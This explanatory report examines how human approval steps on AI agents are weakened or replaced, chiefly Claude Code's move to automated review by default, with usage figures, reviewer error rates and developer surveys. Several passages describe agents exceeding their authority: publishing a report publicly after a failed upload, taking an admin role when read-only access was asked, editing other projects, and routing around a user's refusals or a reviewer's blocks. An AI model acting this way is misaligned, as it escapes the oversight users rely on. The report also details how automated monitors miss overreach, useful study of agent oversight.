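# Are human approval steps on AI agents being removed, and what happens when they are?

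## What an approval step is and the ways it can disappear

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in several steps, choosing each one as it goes and acting on files, websites, accounts or other software. Many agents stop before some of those actions and wait for a person to allow or refuse them. Each of these stops is an approval step, and the message that asks for the decision is a permission prompt. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 21 agent products as they stood in April 2026 and found approval steps in 15.

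The case for approval steps is that an agent can delete the wrong folder or pay the wrong supplier, and its developers cannot list beforehand everything it might do because it chooses its own actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a person has to judge those actions while the agent is running, an arrangement that regulators and companies usually call a "human in the loop". This takes time and attention, and the people who have to answer the prompts can often stop them from appearing. There is much less evidence on whether more goes wrong without approval steps than on whether the steps survive in daily use.

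### Between a proposed action and its execution

A language model on its own produces only text. To act, it needs tools, which are functions that a developer describes to the model, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes the cycle. The application sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model returns a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and the values to use, such as the refund tool with order 4471 and 30 dollars. No money moves until the application's own code carries out the call. The application then sends the result back to the model, which either answers the user or produces another call.

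An approval step comes between an agent's tool call and the code that carries it out. The application holds the call, shows a person what it would do, and runs it only if the person approves. The pause may last two seconds at a developer's terminal or until the next morning in a business process. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, describes a workflow that stops, sends the request to a reviewer's mailbox or queue, and resumes when the reviewer answers. If nobody answers within the time limit, the usual fallback is to block the action.

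Many calls never reach a person. According to the AI company Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code puts each call through these checks in order: user-installed scripts that vet calls, rules that deny, rules that require an approval prompt, the session's permission mode, and rules that allow. Only a call that none of these has approved or refused goes to the application's approval routine, which normally asks the user. A setting that approves the call at an earlier check therefore prevents the prompt from appearing.

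### Five ways to lose the human step

The most direct way to remove an approval step is to switch it off. In bypass mode, the agent acts without permission prompts or automated review. A developer who wants an agent to update a website's software libraries over lunch might use this mode because otherwise the agent would wait at the first prompt until the developer came back. Claude Code still stops a few actions in this mode by default, such as deleting the user's whole home directory. Anthropic's *Permission modes* recommends the mode only for isolated machines where the agent cannot damage anything that matters, but people use it elsewhere too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports that some users accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

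A user can also narrow approval with allow rules, standing settings that let a class of actions run without a prompt. For example, someone whose mail assistant asks before sending each calendar invitation can tick "always allow" for invitations, and the assistant will then ask only about other messages. This is fine if the class is as harmless as it looks, but in coding it often isn't. A rule that allows any command beginning with "python" covers every Python program, including one that the agent wrote a minute ago. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had exactly this rule. According to AWS, such grants move human judgement from the moment of the action to the moment of the grant, and a grant with no limits leaves a whole class of actions without human control. Wang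 and colleagues point out that each "always allow" widens what the agent may do, while the products offer no systematic way to narrow it again.

Automated review replaces the person with a second model that judges each proposed action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case from the company's own work in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The reviewing model blocked the attempt, and the user was asked what to do next. In bypass mode, nothing would have been able to block it. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the manual for the equivalent feature in its coding agent Codex, states that the reviewer has nothing to review if the user has set approvals to "never". New Claude Code sessions now start with automated review by default, so the survey by Wang and colleagues is out of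 date where it says that no deployed product trusted a model alone to decide whether an action is safe.

With review of finished work, the agent acts first and a person checks the result later. For example, an engineer might start an agent in the evening and read its proposed code change the next morning. Anthropic reports that the self-driving company Nuro works this way with overnight research agents. Later review is reasonable for a code change, because the change waits until someone merges it and version control keeps the old files. But it can't stop an email that has already been sent or a payment that has cleared. An agent that edits code overnight usually runs commands too, and their side effects may not appear in the change the engineer reads.

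Finally, the step can stay in place while people stop using it. For example, a clerk might approve the fortieth refund of the afternoon without opening the order. This is rubber-stamping, or approval without judgement. It is the hardest of the five to see from outside because careful and careless approvals leave the same entry in the log. AWS warns that sending every agent action to a human reviewer leads to rubber-stamping. Carelessness isn't always the cause, however. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt for the command `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Even someone who reads that prompt carefully learns almost nothing about what the command will do.

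In practice, these mix. The same developer can have a dozen allow rules, approve the remaining prompts with little attention, and read the finished code carefully.

### Approval fatigue, automation bias and their history

Two ideas from older research explain most of the rubber-stamping. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes with repeated permission prompts. It is related to what security researchers call habituation, the fading response to any warning that people see again and again. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Unlike fatigue, which builds up over many prompts, automation bias can undermine even the first approval. Mitchell and colleagues trace the wider problem to Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does by itself, the more its operator loses the skill and awareness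 of the situation needed to step in during an emergency.

Windows Vista introduced a mass audience to approval prompts, asking for confirmation before any change to the computer's core settings. In *User Account Control*, published in October 2008, Microsoft vice president Fathi reported that home users with administrator rights approved 89% of the prompts, and 91% after the first service pack. In one laboratory study, only 13% of participants could give specific details of why they were seeing a prompt, and some did not remember seeing one. Some expert users had turned the feature off. Fathi worried that people were answering out of habit. Microsoft's remedy was an early case of narrowed approval. According to Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*, Windows 7 by default asked only when a program tried to change the computer, and no longer when the user changed a Windows setting.

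People do not click through every warning. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past 9% to 23% of the warnings about malicious and fraudulent sites. They continued past 33.0% of the warnings about a site's security certificate in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome, a difference that Akhawe and Felt attributed largely to how each browser presented the warning. They also found that users paid less attention as warnings became more frequent. The design and number of prompts therefore both matter, and people who ignore one kind of prompt may still heed another.

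Approval prompts from agents have a problem that browser warnings mostly lacked. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a person needs to judge an action may be in an earlier step, or in a file that the prompt does not show. A long run of approvals is therefore ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews and survey responses from software practitioners, advises against treating such a run as a stable preference, since it may reflect fatigue. An agent that turned the run into an allow rule could go on allowing actions because the person had once been too tired to check them.

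### Three measures that are easy to confuse

Studies of approval steps report three quantities. The approval rate is the share of permission prompts that people approve, whether or not the actions are safe. The catch rate is the share of dangerous or unauthorised actions that a reviewer, human or automated, blocks. Harm per session is the average damage an agent's actions do in a work session. Because damage is hard to quantify, researchers may instead report the share of sessions with serious harm.

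The approval rate is the easiest to collect, but it is a surprisingly poor guide to the other two. In an invented example, an agent produces 1,000 permission prompts, 5 of them for dangerous actions. A perfect reviewer refuses the 5 and approves the other 995, for an approval rate of 99.5%. A second reviewer catches only 13.6% of dangerous actions, the rate Anthropic measured for people in a test. On average, this reviewer refuses 0.68 of the 5 and approves everything else, for an approval rate of about 99.9%.

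| Reviewer (invented example) | Safe actions approved, of 995 | Dangerous actions approved, of 5 | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 995 | 0 | 99.5% | 100% |
| Catches 13.6% of dangerous actions | 995 | 4.32 | 99.9% | 13.6% |
| Approves everything | 995 | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses five safe actions by mistake | 990 | 5 | 99.5% | 0% |

If five of an agent's 1,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of the requests, and a reviewer who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. A reviewer who refuses five harmless requests and approves all the dangerous ones also has an approval rate of 99.5%.

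An approval rate can show that people miss dangerous actions, but only if we know what share of the prompts are dangerous. Let *r* be the share of prompts that people refuse and *d* the share that are dangerous. Even if every refusal blocked a dangerous action, people would catch at most *r*/*d* of the dangerous actions. If they approve 99.9% of prompts and 0.5% are dangerous, they catch at most 0.1/0.5, or 20%. In ordinary use, however, nobody has labelled the prompts, so *d* is unknown. Anthropic reports a 97% approval rate for Claude Code and reads it as a sign of reflexive clicking. With the same *d*, *r*/*d* would be 6, which puts no limit on the catch rate. The clicking may well be reflexive, but the 97% rate cannot establish that, since a perfect reviewer in this example would approve 99.5% of prompts.

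OpenAI has published a real case of the same pattern. Its automated reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests from Codex to act outside the sandbox, the restricted area where the agent can work freely. When Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions, it refused 90.3% of them. The two figures come from different sets of actions, so they shouldn't be combined into a single score, but they show that a reviewer can approve nearly all everyday requests and still stop most of the actions it should.

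The catch rate is closer to what matters, but it has gaps too. A reviewer who refuses every action catches 100% of the dangerous ones but makes the agent useless, so Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also reports the share of harmless actions that the reviewer blocks. The catch rate also doesn't measure how often an agent attempts dangerous actions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one agent attempts 2 dangerous actions in 1,000 sessions and its reviewer catches half, while another attempts 20 and its reviewer catches 90%. The second reviewer has the higher catch rate but lets through two dangerous actions instead of one. The catch rate leaves out actions that an allow rule has already approved, even destructive ones, because they never reach the reviewer. It also counts a deleted scratch file the same as a deleted customer database.

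Only a count of harm covers all of this, and it has to compare similar work done with and without the human step. In the cleanest version, a company would randomly choose which sessions require human approval, keep the agent, its tasks and its access the same, and then add up the lost data, leaked secrets, mistaken payments and hours of repair in both groups. Random assignment matters because people otherwise choose when to drop the approval prompts. If they follow Anthropic's advice and use bypass mode only on disposable machines, those sessions will show little harm for reasons unrelated to the missing prompts.

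Existing studies have parts of this design. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of approving actions, but every group had some form of review, and the study measured how much overreach was blocked in a simulation. Anthropic counted harm in real sessions under manual approval and under automated review, but it included only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, and it did not randomly assign users to the two kinds of review. Serious harm is also rare, so an experiment would need many sessions. If harm occurred in 1 session in 1,000 with the human step and 2 in 1,000 without it, each group would need roughly 23,500 sessions for an 80% chance of detecting the doubling at the usual 5% significance level. That is far more than a laboratory study with a few hundred volunteers could run, but the companies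 that run the most popular agents could probably do it easily.

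## Claude Code: from asking every time to automated review by default

Until August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code asked users for permission before almost every command by default. New users now start with automated review and see a prompt only in special cases. Anthropic made the change in stages and published usage figures along the way. They show that many users had given up much of the approval step before the company changed the default. Nearly all of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product.

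### Asking before every command

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the post that introduced automated review, describes the original default as deliberately conservative. The agent could read the project's files without asking, but it needed approval for each file write and each shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system that can do anything from listing a folder to erasing it). But this meant users couldn't start a large task and walk away.

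Users faced many prompts because the agent took many actions per instruction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each instruction set off around 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. A typical session had about four instructions, or roughly 40 actions. Many of those would have been file reads, but if even half needed permission, the user had 20 prompts to answer. The users best able to judge the actions also had more of them to review. Sessions in which the user showed expert knowledge of the task had about 12 actions per instruction, against 5 for novices.

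Anthropic lists two ways users avoided the approval prompts. They could run the agent in a sandbox, which is safe but takes upkeep, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. Or they could use bypass mode, which needs no upkeep but doesn't protect them. Anthropic included the word "dangerously" in the name of the option that turns it on.

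At least one user built something in between. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a script by Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, that sent each pending action to a small model. The model approved the routine ones, about 90%, and the script passed anything sensitive to a person over Slack. Zhou shelved it when Anthropic's version came out. Anthropic's reviewer normally hands a blocked action back to the agent, which looks for another route, instead of sending it to a person.

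### Experienced users approved less and interrupted more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published on 18 February 2026, gave the first detailed figures on how people supervise Claude Code. The figures cover interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

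Anthropic reads the gradual rise as a sign of growing trust, but adds that some users may just have been adjusting the settings to their taste. The rise could also partly reflect which users remain in the sample. Even someone who signed up on the first eligible day would have needed about five sessions a day, weekends included, to reach 750 by the time the study appeared. The users at the experienced end of the curve are therefore very heavy users, and some of them may have disliked prompts from the start.

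The same experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder was less favourable, saying that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but about 91% of experienced users' turns still ran without an interruption.

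In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Others had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Anthropic does not list stopping a dangerous action among the common reasons. Users mostly interrupt to steer the work. Interrupting can fail as a safeguard because the action has already started, and a command that deletes a folder can finish before the user can stop it.

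The agent can also involve a person by asking a question. Claude Code asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and when it stopped on its own, 11% of the time it was to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic encouraged other developers to train their models to ask when a task is ambiguous. But according to Anthropic's current manual, automated review also steers the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. A user who moves to automated review loses most of the permission prompts and probably some of these questions.

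In advice to policymakers at the end of the February study, Anthropic argued that rules requiring a person to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The usage data support the claim about friction, but they can't test the claim about safety because the study didn't measure how many dangerous actions people caught or how much harm followed. Five weeks later, Anthropic released its own alternative to approving every action.

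### How automated review decides

That alternative is called auto mode. Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026) lists it as a research preview. At first it was available only on the Team plan, and users had to turn it on.

Most actions never reach the reviewer. According to Anthropic, the application lets file reads and searches through because they change nothing, and lets the agent edit files inside the project folder because the user can review those edits later through version control. Narrow allow rules, such as one for running a code formatter, still apply. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one covering every Python command, because they would let the commands most capable of damage skip the check. For a user with a broad rule, auto mode is therefore stricter than "manual" mode, which runs the commands covered by that rule without any check.

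Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes beyond the project folder go to the reviewer. It receives the user's messages, the agent's actions and the project's standing instructions. It does not receive the agent's own explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to make a bad decision. It also does not receive the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate check scans that material and warns the agent if something looks suspicious. With this limited context, the reviewer sometimes cannot determine why the agent picked a particular target.

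The reviewer then has to work out what the action would do and whether the user authorised it. An action is not authorised just because it is relevant to the task. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a project) does not authorise the agent to delete the copies on a shared server. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Anthropic reports that the reviewer detected the mismatch.

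The reviewer follows a list of rules on what to block unless the user has clearly allowed it. In March, the list had just over twenty rules, which covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources and getting around other people's checks. The list in Anthropic's current manual is much longer, and a few of its rules protect human approval elsewhere. By default, the agent may not merge a code change that no human has approved, and may not start another agent that runs without approval or a sandbox.

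Users can adjust this in conversation. If a user says "don't push", pushing is blocked until the user lifts the restriction. The instruction can be lost when the application condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for any restriction that must stay in place. To give permission, the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, and the permission normally covers only that one action.

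When the reviewer blocks something, the agent gets a reason and usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the application goes back to permission prompts. Automated review resumes once the user approves the waiting action. Users can also write rules that always require a prompt, even in auto mode, for example before code leaves their machine.

This fallback brings in a person only when the reviewer keeps blocking an action. If the reviewer wrongly allows a dangerous action, the action runs without anyone seeing a prompt.

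### The first published error rates

Anthropic published error rates for both kinds of mistake in March. The review starts with a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. A second stage involves longer reasoning, but runs only on the actions the first flags.

| Actions tested | Error counted | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
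| 52 real actions that overreached | Overreach missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Leak missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass makes the tool usable by greatly reducing false alarms. The first pass alone would block about one harmless action in 12. Anthropic accepted that the second pass also clears some actions that the first rightly flagged, which more than doubles the share of overreach that the tool misses.

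The 17% figure matters most because it comes from 52 actions that really happened. With only about 9 misses among those 52, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

The way the 52 actions were chosen is a bigger problem than their number. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder to detect. The set also can't be used to compare the reviewer with people, because some of the actions were included because a person caught them.

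Anthropic said auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who used bypass mode, but "arguably a regression" for people who approved every action carefully. It was meant for the first group and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort. Anthropic said it should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and the launch post still recommended isolated environments.

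### What users had already switched off by June

Anthropic brought auto mode to the Pro plan, for individual subscribers, as an option in the week of 18 May. In the first week of June, Anthropic (2026) also made it available as an option to customers who reach its models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. In early July, Anthropic renamed the old ask-first mode from "default" to "Manual", according to the release notes in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*. The settings file accepts either name for this mode, which is no longer the default.

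Meanwhile, many users were weakening the prompts in their own ways. Anthropic released these figures for June 2026:

| Measure | Counted among | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had written an allow rule for shell commands | Active command-line users | 49.5% |
| Had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | Users | 62% |
| Started in bypass mode | Interactive sessions | 25% |

The first share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were broad. Anthropic writes that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which gives the agent much the same freedom. It is not clear whether those are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written rules. The share of active users who had effectively let the agent run any command without asking was nearly half in the first case and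 about a quarter in the second.

The 62% should be read more cautiously. It combines people who turned off all checks with people who once ticked a box for a single command, and it counts anyone who had ever done either, so it is a poor measure of how they usually worked. The 25% is a better guide to daily practice because it counts sessions, though a heavy user who always starts in bypass mode affects it more than someone who opens the tool once a week. The 25% also shouldn't be compared with February's 20% to 40% to find a trend, since the earlier study covered only people who had joined since September and used a different measure.

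Even with those reservations, the figures show that Anthropic's August decision replaced an approval step that many users had already greatly loosened or switched off.

### The approval rate and the rejected plans

Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of the remaining prompts in March and 97% in August, so refusals fell from 7% to 3% in under five months. Neither post gives the number of prompts or the period they came from, so the drop is hard to interpret. People may have grown more careless, the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions as the models improved, or the users who refused most often may have moved to another mode. A growing number of allow rules should have lowered the approval rate, because they remove prompts for commands people always approve and leave the more doubtful ones.

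Anthropic contrasts the 97% with how users respond to plans, which the agent can write and ask them to accept before it changes anything. Users rejected 39% of those plans, which Anthropic takes as evidence that people look harder at some requests than at others. That seems right, but a rejected plan is often just a request for changes. According to Anthropic's manual, the option that rejects a plan keeps the agent planning and lets the user say what to do differently. A developer might choose it because the plan puts a button on the wrong page. When users refuse a command, it's more often because they don't want the agent to do it at all. The 39% shows that people read plans and have opinions about them, but it doesn't show whether they would spot a dangerous step in one.

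Plans are probably also easier to judge than permission prompts. The user sees a plan once, in ordinary language, before the work begins, whereas a prompt appears during the work and may show only a line of code.

### August 14: the default changes

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode. The change took effect on 14 August (Hall, *PSA*, 2026). Anthropic also stopped charging these users for the extra computing the reviewer uses. People who had chosen a different starting mode kept it, though some were asked once whether they wanted to switch.

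In March, auto mode was meant for people who would otherwise skip the checks. In August it became the default for everyone on those plans, including the careful approvers for whom Anthropic had called it a possible regression. By then Anthropic had new evidence about how well people review commands. Most of 1,053 paid testers had approved a dangerous command in a test, and manual approval did worse than auto mode in a comparison of flagged sessions. Anthropic was asking whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts".

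That is a sensible question for choosing a default, since a default applies to whoever doesn't change it. But the minority of developers who read every command before approving it may still do better in manual mode, and can return to it with a keystroke. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that real customers depend on. Users who keep the default have to remember to do this.

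The remaining prompts also steer people towards automated review. In manual mode, a prompt for a shell command can now include an option that both approves the command and switches to auto mode. When the agent presents a plan, the first option is usually to accept it and continue in auto mode.

### Enterprise and cloud customers

In August, auto mode stayed optional for Enterprise plans, developers who pay for direct access to the models, and customers of the big cloud providers. Anthropic said it planned to change their default "in the coming month".

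The change took a little longer. According to Anthropic's release notes, it reached outside cloud providers on 25 September. Three days later it covered every plan and provider, for interactive sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. Administrators can set a different starting mode or turn auto mode off for the whole organisation. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US law on health data, still start in manual mode, but they can switch to auto mode or even bypass mode.

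On 29 September, Anthropic extended the new default to some scripted runs, in which another program starts the agent and nobody may be watching. On 16 October, it moved those runs back to manual mode, without giving a reason in the release notes. Manual mode is a stricter default, but it does not by itself bring back human approval in these runs. If the developer has provided no way to ask a person, the agent cannot take any action that needs approval unless a rule already allows it.

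### October: beyond coding

On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before their default changed. In Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the setting is called "Automatically approve". According to Anthropic's help page, it is on by default for new tasks on those three plans and off by default for Enterprise.

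The extension matters because the data in Anthropic's August article, by the company's own account, apply specifically to Claude Code. Anthropic says it used those findings to strengthen auto mode across all its products, but it published no matching error rates for the other apps with the October update. An agent that handles calendars and email also has fewer ways to undo a mistake than one that edits code.

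In November, Anthropic extended the same approach to agents that other companies build. Its setup tool for these agents now applies a policy called "Judge risky actions" to a new agent's built-in tools by default. The developer has to ask for "run without asking" to drop the review.

Anthropic also added a human approval step in one product. On 14 October, it gave Claude in Slack, the workplace chat program, a private card with the options "Allow once" and "Deny" for actions in connected services that need the user's approval. The agent had previously refused such actions automatically, so the change made it more useful and left the user in charge of them.

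### Codex and other coding agents

OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature, Auto-review, and a Full Access mode, which Anthropic tested alongside its own bypass mode in a security comparison it commissioned. The existence of these modes doesn't show which one a new Codex user gets by default.

| Agent | Starting point if nobody changes the settings |
|---|---|
| Claude Code in a terminal or VS Code | Automated review, on every plan and provider |
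| Claude Code under the HIPAA configuration | A person approves |
| Claude Code started by a script | Actions that need approval do not run unless the developer has arranged approval |
| Cowork on Pro, Max and Team | Automated review |
| Cowork on Enterprise | Automated review is off |
| OpenAI's Codex | Unclear; automated review and full access are both available |

The makers of Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Google's coding agents set their own defaults, so Anthropic's changes are not evidence of what those companies do. The survey by Wang and colleagues dates from April, four months before Anthropic's switch, so it can't show whether other companies have followed.

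### What early adopters report

Anthropic published stories about three corporate customers on the day of the August announcement. It chose the customers and wrote the stories itself, so the stories can show how satisfied users work but not how often things go wrong.

Vorwerck reports that Zhou at Nuro uses auto mode for all coding work, often with three or four sessions open at once. One agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 employees and made auto mode their default. Its platform engineering manager, Evan Magnussen, recalls that maintaining lists of approved commands by hand was tedious. Martin Emde, an engineer at Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, had run 2,425 sessions since December and said auto mode removed the repeated prompts without compromising safety.

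The only figure that bears on safety comes from Gusto, where about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one blocked action. Gusto and Anthropic both take this as a sign that the reviewer is working. They may be right, but false alarms alone could produce a similar figure. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as it did in Anthropic's March test, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block. To find out, Gusto would have to check whether the blocked actions were dangerous.

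The productivity figures have a similar gap. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for review). Those users weren't randomly assigned to auto mode, and people who already produce a lot of code have the most reason to adopt it. Vorwerck adds that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. A large increase was almost guaranteed, since the old default was designed to interrupt people for approval.

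Three of these enthusiastic users still approve some actions themselves, when the action could break a live system or someone else will see it. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and checks each of the agent's tool calls by hand. Zhou switches back to individual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's code, and reads each review before it goes out. Magnussen has configured auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails to other people.

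## What developers say they do with permission prompts

Anthropic's logs record which settings people choose and which button they press, but not whether they read the prompt first, or why someone who checks every line of code approves a shell command at a glance. Three research teams asked developers about their habits and published the results in 2026. Most of the developers said they still refuse some requests or examine them closely, but many approve the rest with little attention, and those who check code carefully don't always check the agent's actions as carefully.

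### Who answered

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The researchers recruited for five weeks in August and September, at first mostly through LinkedIn and then through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Participants could receive $6. The researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, 251 of them because they were completed too quickly. All 251 came from the LinkedIn group, so this rule strongly affected who remained in the sample, though the main results pointed the same way in both groups. Of the remaining developers, about 64% lived in the United States, half used agents every day and 79% used Claude Code.

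Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, mainly from their own professional network. Half worked in Sweden, and 13 were at companies with more than 500 employees. The researchers then based an unpaid survey on the interview findings and shared it through industry contacts, Reddit and social media. Of the 115 respondents, 107 had noticed agents asking for permission or weren't sure whether they had, and these 107 answered the questions about prompts. They could often pick several answers, so the percentages can add up to more than 100%.

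*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) has the oldest data, from interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, the researchers' employer. The researchers had wanted a wider mix, but developers at other firms hesitated to talk, partly because of confidentiality agreements. The interviews give the fullest account of how people supervise an agent from start to finish, but they took place more than six months before Claude Code offered automated review.

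### Reading, skimming and approving by default

Just under half of Salerno's respondents (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully. A third (33.6%) skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. Some look for a specific detail, such as the file the agent names (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, because people were reporting on themselves.

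Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of action, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

The gap between 64% and those lower figures also suggests that careless approval is concentrated among developers who are lax about several types of action. If being lax about one type were unrelated to being lax about another, even a rate of 21% for each of the seven types would mean that about 81% of developers were lax about at least one. The actual figure, 64%, is well below that.

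Developers also differ a lot in how much freedom they give their agents. Wu and colleagues had respondents rate the agent's independence in 11 kinds of work, from close supervision to working alone. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in those ratings, compared with only 2% for differences between kinds of work. More people gave agents high autonomy in testing (53%) than in security and compliance (39%), but some people were strict about everything and others about very little. The tools may encourage developers to treat different kinds of work alike, since many agents apply one permission setting to a whole session or project.

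Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a larger survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April, found that 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% block agents from making unapproved changes to a system. It isn't clear whether those shares include the 41% of respondents who use no agents at work. Even if they cover only agent users, they are consistent with the less reassuring results of the other surveys, because people can keep an approval step without paying attention to it. In Wu's sample, 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions and 64% often approved some type of action without close review, so at least 27% did both and would be counted as restricting their agents in Stack Overflow's survey.

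### What people still refuse

The answers to Salerno's survey show where people narrow approval.

| Request or circumstance | What respondents said | Share of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to read but not change | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Agent works in an isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Access has clear limits | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
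| Request does not fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
| Access to sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Access to email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
| Full administrator rights | Would never grant | 56.1% |
| Deletion | Would never grant | 23.4% |

Among respondents, 76.6% said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. One interviewee had seen an agent ask to delete the C drive, normally the main disk of a Windows computer. This developer asks the agent to explain any deletion request and, if the reason is good, prefers to do the deletion by hand. Others give blanket approval for most things but keep certain commands, credentials or sensitive code off limits. Only 22.4% of respondents want the agent to ask every time.

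These boundaries are sensible, but they describe only what people would knowingly allow. Someone who would never give an agent their passwords can still approve a script that reads them, because the prompt may show only the script's name. In one survey, 61.7% ruled out access to sensitive data, while in another, 21% said they often approve requests to read secrets without looking closely. Both figures can be right, since the surveys asked different people different questions. But it is probably also easier to say "never" in a questionnaire than in the middle of a task.

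Granting permission by type of action also leaves room for an agent to overreach within what it is allowed to do. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The developer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want tools to let people rule out an entire approach as well as a single action, so that a developer could answer either "don't read this file" or "don't do anything that needs my password".

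### Why people loosen their approval

Developers most readily cite speed as the reason. One of Salerno's interviewees said that having to approve everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said they couldn't go through all the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes a similar complaint about hundreds of prompts per session. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing the same kinds of request again and again.

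Three interviewees pay less attention to permission prompts when the agent runs in a sandbox, which limits the damage it can do. In the survey, 55.1% of respondents are more willing to grant permission when safeguards constrain risky actions, and 57.0% are more willing when they trust the tool or its maker from experience or reputation. With three hours to deliver, one interviewee would read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked.

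Some of these reasons are better than others. A sandbox is a good reason to read less, because it limits what a bad command can reach whether or not anyone is paying attention. A deadline is a poor reason, because it doesn't make the command any safer. A long record of good behaviour is somewhere in between, because it provides some evidence about ordinary tasks but little about the rare bad action that the approval step is there to stop.

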